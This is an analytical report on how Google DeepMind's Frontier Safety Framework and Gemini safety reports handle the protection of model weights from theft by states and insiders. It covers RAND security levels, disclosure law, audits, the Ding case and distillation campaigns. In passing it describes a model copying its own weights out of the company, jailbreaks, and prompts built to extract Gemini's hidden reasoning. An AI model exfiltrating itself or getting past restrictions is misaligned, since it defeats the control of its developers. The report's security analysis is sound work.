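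Shah and colleagues accept that attackers or insiders can get past some of these defences, so the third layer is confidential computing, which runs the model inside a protected part of the chip called a hardware enclave. Before using the model, a remote user can check that the enclave is genuine and running the expected code.

Confidential computing is easier to apply to a finished model than to one in training. Shah and colleagues write that using enclaves during training requires bigger changes to the infrastructure and makes it harder for engineers to find and fix problems. A company could therefore protect its deployed model fairly well but have less protection for the checkpoints of its next one.

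These proposals are much closer to RAND's SL3 and SL4 than anything in SAIF, and more informative than the footnotes in the FSF. But the paper does not link any of them to a CCL or a security level, or say which of them Google already used. Its discussion of weights mentions insiders but not states.

### The argument about models that can hack

In the cyber entry, Google DeepMind accepts that a model able to greatly assist cyberattacks "might be of interest to well-resourced state actors". It still concludes that higher security is "likely not warranted", because if a state stole the model, defenders could limit the damage by using AI to strengthen their own systems, and society would adapt in other ways. Higher security would also slow the company's innovation, whether or not anyone ever attempted a theft.

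DeepMind was less certain in version 2.0, where it wrote only that it was unclear whether a theft would do more harm than good, because defence might improve along with attack. It has not published evidence that explains why it became more confident in version 3.0.

The argument's most important premise, that automated defence will limit the damage, has some merit. Defenders can use the same kind of model to find flaws in their own software, and they have easier access to the code than an attacker does. Shah and colleagues suggest working with power companies to fix vulnerabilities, writing hardened software, and reducing the false alarms that make intrusions hard to spot. If defenders did all this before the theft, an attacker with a stolen model would find much less to exploit.

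Finding a flaw with AI may take minutes, but fixing it takes longer. The owner has to write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine, and a hospital or power station can't always restart its systems right away. An attacker needs only one unfixed machine. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), early polling of experts suggests that AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term. A state could also steal a model before its release and so have it before any defender outside the company.

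A stolen model could be much better at hacking than anything the state could download. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes a joint test by British and American government institutes, published in July 2026. The most severe outcome in the test was arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target machine. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, achieved this on none of 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20. The gap is narrowing, but a thief would have had a large advantage that summer.

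**Society will adapt in response to a theft.** This premise is the weakest, because people can respond only to a theft they know about, and an intelligence service has good reason to keep its theft of a model secret. DeepMind could reply that society will adapt to the existence of such models, whether or not someone steals one. That reply works fairly well once a model is on sale and everyone can see what it can do, but not for a model DeepMind hasn't announced.

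**Higher security would slow innovation too much.** There is good evidence for this at SL4. RAND expected SL4 to reduce productivity much more than the lower levels, and enclaves, for example, make engineers' work harder. The evidence is weaker for SL3. RAND lists many SL3 measures among those that frontier companies could mostly complete within about a year. According to the *Financial Times*, OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 in December 2026, and neither had obviously stopped innovating. DeepMind nevertheless rejects all the higher levels without considering SL3 separately.

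The entry also considers only the harm from cyberattacks. A state could use the same model to improve its own AI, analyse intelligence or catch up with American companies. Google DeepMind acknowledges that it bases these levels only on severe risks, and that other considerations may lead it to apply stricter security. Google has commercial reasons to do so, but if it protects its hacking-capable models from states, it does so for reasons outside the FSF.

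DeepMind's argument is therefore a decent case against requiring SL4 for every model that is good at hacking, but a much weaker case for stopping at SL2+.

### Speeding up AI research and automating it

DeepMind is more worried about the theft of models that can improve AI itself. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development, and SL4 for one that can, at roughly the same total cost, do the work of any Google team trying to improve AI capabilities.

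Both recommendations rest on the concern that someone who steals a model that can do AI research, unlike someone who steals a hacking model, may be able to use it to build more powerful models of every kind. Google DeepMind wrote in *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that the uncontrolled spread of such abilities could make it much harder for society to manage rapid progress in AI.

The two levels differ because the weights would be more useful on their own in one case than in the other. DeepMind expects models to accelerate research when staff have built them into their workflows, rather than on their own. A thief who took only the weights would lack the surrounding software, data and experienced people, so DeepMind thinks the weights do not justify security that would substantially hinder innovation. A model that fully automates research would depend much less on these resources,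 and a thief with enough computing power could put it to work. For such a model, DeepMind recommends "exceptional security" despite this drawback.

The distinction makes sense, but the argument for stopping at SL3 assumes that the thief takes only the weights. A state that has broken into the company could take the surrounding software and documents too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that the know-how behind AI is spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and that a spy can learn some of it from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. They identified 44 ways to obtain it. If the model's value comes from the workflow, the company needs to protect the workflow too, but the FSF's security levels cover only the weights.

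SL3 could also apply too late. In version 2.0, the lower threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development. Google DeepMind removed "can" in version 3.0, so a model now has to have produced the acceleration already. A thief could steal the model before SL3 applied, while the company was still learning how to use it. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds should give some warning before a model reaches a CCL, but in version 3.1 the company says it may choose the specific protections only once the model gets there.

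Even SL4 may not be enough for a model that automates AI research. SL4 covers only a state's routine operations, and stealing such a model could well be a top priority if DeepMind is right that it could quickly lead to much more powerful ones. DeepMind does not recommend SL5 for anything. That may be realistic, since RAND thought in 2024 that the necessary measures might take around five years, but it leaves the FSF with no recommended defence against the strongest attackers for the model they would probably most want to steal.

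Models may reach these thresholds soon. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, November 2026) discusses a report suggesting that AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's AI development, and similar but less alarming evidence from OpenAI. Google, by contrast, reported in October that it had found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. If Google's models reach the higher threshold in 2027, the company will have had far less than RAND's five years to prepare for attacks by the most capable states.

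### How much one company's security achieves

In all three versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind says its recommendations "will only be effective if the entire frontier AI field applies them". It calls this a "collective-action problem", because each company pays for its own security but society gets much of the benefit only if the others pay too. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind also said that its own adoption of the framework "may depend on" whether other organisations adopted similar protocols. It dropped that sentence in version 3.0.

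The claim holds when a thief can find an equally good model elsewhere. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, and a state has a 30% chance of stealing each one in a given year. If the attempts are independent, the state has about a 66% chance of getting at least one. If one company makes theft impossible, the chance falls only to 51%. The drop may be even smaller, because the state can shift its effort to the other two companies. All three have to improve their security to bring the chance close to zero.

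The claim fails when one company's model is well ahead of the rest. The state can then steal that ability only from the leader, which can reduce the chance of theft from 30% to nearly zero by itself. These invented figures oversimplify both cases, but the value of one company's security does depend on how far ahead its model is.

Most real cases fall somewhere in between, and where they fall depends on the ability. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, an open-weight model released in December 2025, matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro on many well-known reasoning tests. A thief who wanted only that kind of reasoning had little to gain from breaking into Google. But the British and American test showed a wide gap in hacking ability as late as July 2026. Even if a model is ordinary in one respect, a thief who steals it also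 gets any abilities in which it is far ahead.

If a rival will have an equally capable but poorly protected model in six months, securing the leading model keeps that capability from thieves for up to six months. That delay could matter a great deal for a model that automates AI research, though it might not matter much for a slightly better chatbot. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that automating AI research could set off runaway progress and leave "very little calendar time" to notice and deal with problems.

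DeepMind therefore makes the claim most strongly about models that automate AI research, where it may be least true. It emphasises that the whole field must adopt SL4 for these models. But the first company to build one will, at least briefly, have something that a thief can't get anywhere else, and its own security will matter most then. The claim is more persuasive if Anthropic or OpenAI gets there first, because SL4 at Google would do little to stop a state from stealing the capability from them.

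The collective-action argument is also a better reason to act early than to wait. DeepMind says the necessary security will take time to build, so if each company waits for the rest, none will be ready. A company that works out how to train models inside enclaves makes it easier for others to follow.

### When DeepMind accepts lower security

DeepMind built the same reasoning into its rules on which risks it will accept. Under version 3.1, a model that has reached a CCL can meet the security condition for further development or deployment in any of these ways:

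- The security of its weights reaches the recommended level.
- Google otherwise judges the security to be adequate, for example because it matches or exceeds the security that other companies apply to similar models.
- Google judges that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

The comparison with other companies, which first appeared in version 3.0, lets DeepMind keep to the FSF without reaching the security level it recommends. For example, if a Google model became able to automate AI research and two rivals had similar models at SL3, DeepMind could match them at SL3 even though it recommends SL4. The *Financial Times* report suggests that its rivals' security is no better than SL3.

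DeepMind has a sensible reason for the exception, since extra security at Google prevents less harm if a thief can get the same abilities from a less secure company. But the exception as worded is broader than this reason justifies. A theft from Google could still do harm even if its security matches a rival's, because a state that failed to steal the rival's model might succeed at Google. And if every company has a similar clause, each can cite the others' security as a reason not to improve its own.

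A separate clause that lets DeepMind adjust the recommended levels themselves has also changed. In version 2.0, DeepMind said it might adjust them if a model was not meaningfully different from widely available models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". From version 3.0, the comparison is with publicly available models that have weaker security, which could include very dangerous ones.

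*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that many developers make comparisons like these, judging a model's additional risk against a baseline. Some use human performance or their own previous model, and others use competitors' models. A rival's security is an especially difficult baseline because companies reveal so little about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had made no public security commitments. Google may know more about its rivals' security than the public does, but nobody outside the company could check the comparison.

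It is also unclear who would make the decision. In version 2.0, DeepMind named three internal councils that might review its response when a model came close to a CCL, and said the response might include putting further development on hold. Version 3.0 omitted both the names and the explicit mention of a hold. The GovAI reviewer criticised the governance section in version 3.1 for leaving out who is responsible for which decisions, who can block a deployment, and what happens when internal teams disagree. The reviewer also wanted DeepMind to say when it would involve outside experts and what it would show them. Anthropic has gone further here, promising that outsiders will review its risk reports in some circumstances.

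## What Google reports about the protection of its own models

To find out whether Google has reached a recommended security level, outsiders depend mainly on its safety reports and model cards, which describe a model's abilities, limits and test results. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google promised to disclose its models' capabilities and be open about its risk assessments, but it does not always publish these documents on time. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March, still had no model card. A spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming".

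The table shows how Google's reporting has developed across three later models. It compares each model's results on Google's hacking tests with what Google wrote about protecting the model's weights.

| Model | Hacking tests | Protection of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Solved 4 of 12 hard tasks | States a level (SL2) but lists no measures |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Solved 11 of 12 hard tasks, but none of 13 full attacks | Lists seven measures but states no level |
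| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | Solved all 12 full attacks | No heading about weights in the first 90 pages of the safety report |

A hard task covers one difficult step, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw, while a full attack takes several steps in a row, from scouting a network to breaking into a second machine. The scores are only roughly comparable because Google changed the tools and the number of attempts it gave the models.

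### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the company could not yet tell whether the model had reached the Critical Capability Level (CCL) for CBRN weapons. The main evidence came from 15 experts, eight of them from Google, who tested how much the model would help someone with few resources carry out an attack. They thought it helped substantially with some stages, compared with searching the web. For cyberattacks, the model had passed Google's early-warning alert threshold but not the CCL.

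Google took precautions as if the model might have reached the CBRN CCL. It wrote that its security measures "have already been aligned with RAND SL2", the security level that version 2.0 of the FSF recommended for that CCL. This statement is much more informative than anything in SAIF, because it describes a particular model's security on a public scale.

However, the card gives no other information about the security of the weights. Google did not list any security measures or say who had checked them. "Aligned with" is also vague, since the FSF adopts RAND's goals but not its concrete benchmarks. SL2 is not meant to stop insiders, criminal groups or states.

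Google gave far more detail about its precautions against misuse of the product. It trained the model to withhold dangerous answers, filtered its responses, had software and then people review suspicious use, and could close abusive accounts. Red teams tried to get past these defences, and an internal council reviewed a safety case before the launch. These precautions are useful against malicious customers, but someone who stole the weights would bypass most of them.

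### Gemini 3 Pro

By November 2025, Google had concluded from further analysis that Deep Think had not reached the CBRN level after all. Google found in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that its new model, Gemini 3 Pro, had not reached any CCL either. The new model did not even pass the CBRN alert threshold, although it beat Deep Think on one set of biology questions.

Google changed its method between the two reports, which may explain this odd-looking result. In the later report, it estimated how much extra harm a model would cause in the real world instead of looking mainly at what the model knew. Some evidence supports the new result. Experts found that Gemini 3 Pro's answers were generally accurate but added little to what was already online, and outside testers thought it mostly saved time for people who already had technical training.

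The change also affected what Google had to report about security. The FSF recommends a security level only for a model that has reached a CCL, so Google had no recommended level to measure Gemini 3 Pro against. Google could still have repeated its SL2 claim from three months earlier, but did not.

Google instead wrote a short paragraph about protecting the model's "parameters", another word for weights, from unauthorised access, release and theft. It listed these measures:

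- Identity and access management controls which employees and programs can reach the weights. This is probably the most important item on the list, but its value depends on how many people have access.
- Physical security makes it harder to break into a data centre and take or tamper with the machines.
- Endpoint security protects employees' computers, which a spy might hijack to use an engineer's account.
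- Infrastructure hardening leaves fewer flaws for an intruder to exploit on the servers.
- Red teaming could test all of the above, if the team tries to steal weights. Google did not say whether it does.
- The vulnerability reward programme pays outside researchers for finding flaws.
- Threat detection and response could interrupt a theft that is already under way.

The paragraph explicitly addresses the theft of model weights, but it does not mention insiders or states. Google gave no test results, and it did not mention approval by a second person or a limit on how much data can leave, which RAND expects at SL3. It described a "multi-tiered system" that matches security to risk, but did not say which tier it had chosen for Gemini 3 Pro. Across the two documents, Google claimed SL2 for one model and reported using seven kinds of measure for another, but did not say which measures made up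 SL2 or what level the seven added up to.

Elsewhere, the report mentions states as possible users of AI. Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years, including espionage by states, to estimate how much a model could reduce their cost. It also wrote that most of its scenarios about automated AI research involved well-resourced attackers. Such an attacker could also try to steal the model, but Google did not discuss this in its paragraph on security.

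Google's next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was better at hacking. According to the text quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, the model again passed the alert threshold without reaching the CCL, so the FSF still recommended no particular security level.

### What the framework recommends for Gemini 4 Argon

In October 2026, Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached the Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) for biological weapons and cyberattacks. The model solved all 12 simulated end-to-end attacks, while the previous generation had solved five.

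"Could not rule out" is a weaker finding than "reached", but Google treats the two similarly. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google says it allows a safety margin for the limits of its tests. If it cannot rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it labels the model as having reached it and will "mitigate accordingly". The security recommendation should therefore apply to Argon.

Version 3.1 of the FSF recommends Security Level 2+ for both the CBRN and the cyber CCL, and reaching both does not raise the recommendation. It recommends a higher level only for the AI research CCLs, and Google found that Argon had not significantly accelerated AI research from end to end. Some parts of that research were becoming automated, but people remained involved. The recommended level for Argon is therefore 2+.

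On RAND's scale, 2+ lies between SL2 and SL3, and only SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop states. Even if Google fully meets its own recommendation, that would not show that Argon's weights are safe from a foreign intelligence service. Google DeepMind says that the recommended levels are minimums and that its security may "commonly exceed" them. That could well be true, but the statement doesn't specify a higher level that outsiders could check.

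### Whether Google reports meeting it

The headings of Argon's safety report do not indicate that Google claims Security Level 2+. The "Safety and Security Mitigations" chapter has sections on training, safeguards while the model is running, monitoring after launch, control of the AI and trusted access. No heading before the alignment assessment, which begins on page 90, mentions weights, theft or a security level. Google devotes about eight pages to safeguards against misuse, including separate sections on how well they resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's restrictions) in cybersecurity and in chemistry and biology.

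Headings alone are weak evidence that Google omitted a level. Google could state one under a broader heading, and it put the security paragraph for Gemini 3 Pro near the end of that report. Even if Google stated no level, that would not show it broke its own rules, because version 3.1 also lets the company judge by other means that its security is adequate. But readers would then need to know which method Google had used.

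Google has good reason to keep the details of its defences secret, but stating the security level reveals much less. Google gave the level for Deep Think, and a spy would learn almost nothing useful from a statement that Argon met level 2+, with the date and the name of whoever checked.

### Limited release does not limit theft

Google first gave Argon to a small group of cyber defenders. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the defenders got access through Google's Fairwind Program, and that Argon had already found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's approach to the model's safety on 13 October, almost two weeks later.

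Giving defenders access first makes sense, because they can fix flaws before attackers have a similar tool. But the approach depends on the weights staying secret. If a state had stolen Argon in September, it could have looked for the same flaws alongside the defenders, or before them.

Google DeepMind may also skip its full capability assessment for a low-risk release, for example to a few trusted testers, if the responsible internal body accepts the remaining risk. This is reasonable for misuse, since a hundred vetted customers are easier to monitor than a hundred million unknown ones. But the number of customers has little effect on how hard the weights are to steal, because the full weights exist before any release. The FSF partly reflects this difference. For a model that has reached a misuse CCL, it requires safeguards against misuse only for external release, but it requires security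 for further development as well.

The same questions apply to the later Gemini 4 models. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, ranked Gemini 4 Carbon nine points above Argon on its general index. Only selected users had access to Carbon at the time. Gemini 4 Neon followed on 18 November. General scores do not measure hacking ability, but Carbon is unlikely to be much worse at it than Argon. If Google cannot rule out the same CCLs for these models, the recommended level is again 2+.

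Google DeepMind requires another full assessment of a new version only if the version is materially more capable and the increase could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Google could therefore release a new version without a new finding on either CCL. That would be fine if Argon's security already covered the new version, but outsiders would need to know what that security was to judge whether it did.

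### Google's general infrastructure

Google DeepMind relies partly on Google's general security infrastructure to protect its models. Google Cloud describes guarded buildings, secure logins, and controls on what machines and programs may do. Several of these controls would be significant obstacles to someone trying to steal weights.

Google's servers check digital signatures on their basic software as they start up. This makes it harder for a spy to hide malicious code beneath the operating system, where ordinary security tools might miss it. The checks also help against tampering with a machine before delivery, which RAND considers realistic mainly for states.

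At Google, a second engineer has to review new code before it becomes part of the company's software. A bribed engineer who wrote a program to copy the weights to an outside server would have to get it past a colleague or find a way to run it without review. Code review is one of the more useful controls against an insider who works alone, though not against two who work together.

Google also gives each service (a program that other programs rely on) its own cryptographic identity, and the service's owner can specify which other services may contact it. If the weights can be reached only through such a service, its owner could allow very few others to contact it, perhaps only the systems that train and run the model. An intruder who took over Gmail's servers, for example, would then have no direct route to Gemini's weights.

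Encryption helps against someone who steals a disk or taps a cable between data centres, but not against someone with permission to read the file. Protection against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic, keeps Google's products running but does almost nothing to prevent theft.

These controls probably work best for a finished model that serves customers, because the software around it changes in an orderly way. Research is harder to secure because researchers constantly run new experiments on unfinished models and need to see what happens inside them. A rule that is easy to follow for Gmail could slow them down considerably.

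Google DeepMind says its security measures also protect against a model that copies its own weights out of the company, although RAND did not design its security levels for that case. A model that helps run Google's systems might have some of the same permissions as an engineer. Limits on outgoing data would help prevent either from taking the weights.

### Scorecards that read published documents

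METR's comparison of frontier safety policies, including Google DeepMind's, lists the protection of model weights as one of the elements that these policies have in common. The comparison shows which companies name a security level in their written policies, but METR does not test the companies' security for it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of a July 2025 scorecard, also draws on published material. For Anthropic, it records a 122-page model card with 36 pages on severe risks and two on outside testing. These page counts are a fair measure of how much a company publishes about its tests for dangerous abilities, but they don't measure how easily someone could steal the model.

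Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, published in December 2025, scores disclosure item by item. Google scored zero for disclosure of what it pays for licensed data and of the main sources of its new human-written data. It said it withheld those sources for "safety and security reasons". The scores measure how much a company discloses rather than how secure it is, so a developer that openly described weak defences could outscore one that had excellent defences but disclosed nothing.

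Scorecards like these put useful pressure on companies to publish more, but they cannot reveal a stolen password, a forgotten copy of the weights or an employee with too much access.

### What the law requires Google to disclose

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, is binding, unlike a scorecard. It requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against people inside and outside the company. They must follow the framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they do. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

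The law makes a company's statements about security more credible, but it does not set a minimum level of security or require anyone to test the defences. Companies may also remove details from what they publish to protect trade secrets or their own cybersecurity, as long as they describe the kind of information removed and explain why.

SB 53 is even weaker on thefts that have already happened. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. If an intelligence service copied Argon and quietly used it to improve its own models, the law would probably not require Google to report the theft, even if Google found out.

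The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which Google has signed, is stricter about theft. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must report serious security breaches, including the exfiltration of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning about them, even if no one has been hurt.

The code also requires companies to set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. Google's definition of Security Level 2+ closely matches the first two groups, so the code may have been one reason Google added the level. States fall under "other expected" attackers, which leaves a company some room to decide whether to include them. Leaving them out would be hard to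 justify for a model that, by Google DeepMind's own account, could interest a foreign intelligence service.

Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it has to send the AI Office a report explaining how its security measures meet the goal and how far they match outside guidance such as RAND's study. For Argon, that report should give the kind of explanation that is hard to find in public. However, the public may see only a summary, and the AI Office would be relying on Google's description rather than testing the systems by attacking them.

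### Outside testers and auditors

Outsiders have tested some of Google's AI systems. NCC Group (2025), a British security company, reviewed Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on people's personal data in Google's cloud. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review, including 15 on a public summary. They read source code and examined the overall design, the encrypted connections and the component that runs the models.

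The review covered the privacy of users' data, so it does not show that the weights are safe. But some of the same technology could protect both. For example, the consultants checked the settings of a control on the requests that the system can send to other systems. A similar control on a system that stores weights could stop a hijacked program from sending them out.

A proper test would probably take about six times as much effort as NCC Group's whole review. A team of ten professionals, the size of RAND's OC3 team, would put in roughly 600 person-days over three months. Reviewers have an advantage over thieves because the company gives them documents and code that a thief would have to find. But NCC Group worked remotely, so it could not have tried to enter a data centre or recruit an employee in person.

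Google is one of six companies that have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). These auditors may provide a broader check. The companies signed the accord, a set of voluntary commitments, in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

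That order gives the first auditors little to measure against, and confirming that controls exist does not show that they work. An auditor could confirm that Google has an insider risk team and reviews access to its weights once a year without learning whether a spy with an engineer's account could copy Argon. To find out, the auditor would need permission to attack the systems that store the weights, preferably starting with an ordinary employee's access, as RAND recommends from SL3 upward.

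## What attempts to copy Google's AI show

Real attacks also provide evidence about Google's security, and three kinds are public. Hackers operating from China broke into Google's network in 2009 and stole intellectual property. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied documents about the company's AI chips and data centres in 2022 and 2023. More recently, companies and researchers have distilled Gemini on a growing scale. None of these cases is known to have involved the theft of a frontier model's weights.

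### The intrusion Google disclosed in 2010

In mid-December 2009, Google detected an attack on its corporate network that became known as Operation Aurora. David Drummond, Google's chief legal officer, disclosed it on 12 January 2010 in *A new approach to China*. He called the attack "highly sophisticated and targeted" and said it had led to the theft of intellectual property, but did not say what the attackers took or how they got in.

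Google had evidence that one of the attackers' main goals was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. Google believed they had failed. They seemed to have reached only two accounts, where they saw subject lines and account details such as the creation date, but not the contents of any emails. They had also targeted at least twenty other large companies, in industries from finance to chemicals.

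Google traced the attack to China but did not directly accuse the Chinese government. In *Google's New Approach*, Villeneuve (2010) described the government's role as unclear. The targets suggest a state was behind it, since a commercial rival would have little use for activists' emails, but that is an inference from motive.

Drummond wrote that Google had already used what it learned to make "infrastructure and architectural improvements". He did not describe them, so his statement doesn't show which of Google's current controls began as a response to the attack.

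The intrusion shows that hackers who may have worked for a state once got into Google's network and stole something valuable. It is weak evidence of how hard it would be to steal Gemini's weights now. The attack happened 17 years ago, when Google had no frontier models like today's, and both the company and its attackers have had time to improve since.

### Linwei Ding's theft of chip and data centre secrets

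Ding joined Google in May 2019. He wrote software that helped graphics processors (GPUs), chips widely used for AI, run efficiently in Google's data centres. The timeline below comes mainly from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding begins uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account |
| June 2022 | Ding discusses becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up |
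| October 2022 to March 2023 | Ding stays in China, where he joins meetings to raise money for Rongshu |
| 2 May 2023 | The first series of uploads ends |
| By 30 May 2023 | Ding has founded his own Chinese AI company, Zhisuan |
| 24 November 2023 | Ding presents Zhisuan to investors in Beijing |
| 2 December 2023 | Ding uploads more files, to a second personal account |
| 8 December 2023 | Ding, questioned by Google about the new uploads, signs a statement that he has deleted everything |
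| 26 December 2023 | Ding resigns |
| 29 December 2023 | Google learns about the Beijing presentation, checks Ding's network history and finds the earlier uploads |
| 6 January 2024 | The FBI carries out a search, the day before Ding's one-way flight to Beijing |

Google therefore took about 19 months to discover the first uploads. Ding copied text from internal documents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them from Google's network. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* quotes a Justice Department statement alleging that this got past Google's data loss prevention system, which monitors and records certain transfers.

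The number of files in the government's allegations grew from more than 500 in March 2024 to more than 1,000 in February 2025. By a hearing in June 2026, prosecutors put the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

The trade secrets in the files concerned the machines that train and run AI models. They covered the design of Google's own AI chips (TPUs), its GPU systems, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan* also lists a network card that Google designed for fast communication between machines.

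The charges did not describe model weights among the secrets. Prosecutors did not publish a list of every file, but Ding is very unlikely to have taken the weights of a large model, because he copied material through a notes application. Fourteen thousand pages of plain text come to roughly 40 megabytes. A one-terabyte model is about 25,000 times larger, which makes it impractical to move that way.

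The files could still help someone who had stolen weights or wanted to train a rival model. A thief needs a large, efficient computing system to make good use of a frontier model. Ding told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

According to the indictment, Google used guards, cameras, badges and two-factor authentication, logged employees' file transfers, and restricted network access for staff travelling to countries including China. It also allowed only employees with relevant jobs to see the trade secrets, but Ding had such a job, so this control did not stop him.

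Google also compared badge records with the locations of employees' logins, which should have exposed someone working from abroad while apparently at the office. While Ding was in China, he had another employee scan his badge at the entrance. Cameras recorded this, but investigators did not look at the footage until late December 2023.

Google caught Ding's uploads of 2 December within six days, but its investigators did not find the earlier ones for another three weeks. They widened their search after learning that Ding had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a company, and then quickly found the old uploads in the logs. If he had kept quiet about his new business, those uploads might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

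### Whether Ding was working for a state

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 they replaced these with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. A jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026.

Evidence linking Ding to the Chinese state included his application in late 2023 to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai. He wrote that he planned to help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, trial evidence also showed that he intended to help two state-controlled entities with an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

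Judge Vince Chhabria was not convinced that this proved espionage. The government had based its theft case on Ding's uploads between May 2022 and April 2023, but its evidence about helping state entities came from that autumn. At the June hearing, Chhabria found it very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutors replied that a reasonable jury could find Ding had planned to work with the state from the start.

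On 20 August, Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions and upheld the seven for theft (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September, he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine.

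Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The sanctions show that the American government still regards the theft as a foreign policy matter, but they do not reverse the acquittal.

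On the evidence that survived the partial acquittal, Ding was an insider stealing for his own business, which makes him an OC3 attacker on RAND's scale. The acquittal ruling called his theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That is worrying for Google because the theft still went unnoticed for a year and a half, and an employee with an intelligence service's training and support would probably do better.

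However, design documents are harder to protect than weights in one important way, because engineers have to read them to do their work, and anyone who can read a document can retype, photograph or remember it. Engineers rarely need to see a model's individual numbers, so a company can let them use the weights through restricted software, as RAND recommends at SL3, and limit how much data leaves. RAND's example limit of one gigabyte a month for each researcher would have let all of Ding's text through many times over, but would seriously delay the theft of a terabyte of weights.

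### Distillation of Gemini

In its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 12 February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported more frequent attempts to copy Gemini using its answers. It attributed the attempts to private companies and researchers around the world. It observed no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 by the state hacking groups it tracks.

In one campaign, someone sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to make it reveal its full reasoning. Google normally shows users only a summary of this reasoning, because a new model trained on the full text can learn how to work through a problem as well as what the answer is. The prompts covered many kinds of task and told Gemini to reason in the same language as the user's question. Google's analysts concluded that the aim was probably to copy its reasoning ability in languages other than English.

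Google said its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the full reasoning. It also has defences that can make a model trained on the answers perform worse. But it did not report how well the copying worked, and it said the result had "lowered the risk" of this attack. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) pointed out that such reports are self-assessments in which Google appears as both victim and hero.

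By September, coordinated campaigns were regular and some involved more than 100 million prompts, a thousand times as many as the February example, according to IT Brief Australia's coverage of a later Google threat report. The copiers wanted Gemini's abilities with images, audio and video as well as text. They used proxy systems, stolen login details and fraudulent accounts to hide.

Chinese developers then seem to have turned to Google because its rivals had become harder to copy. In November, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the Chinese company Moonshot had turned to Google after OpenAI and Anthropic blocked it. In December, The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* described a wider rush to extract abilities from the latest Gemini models.

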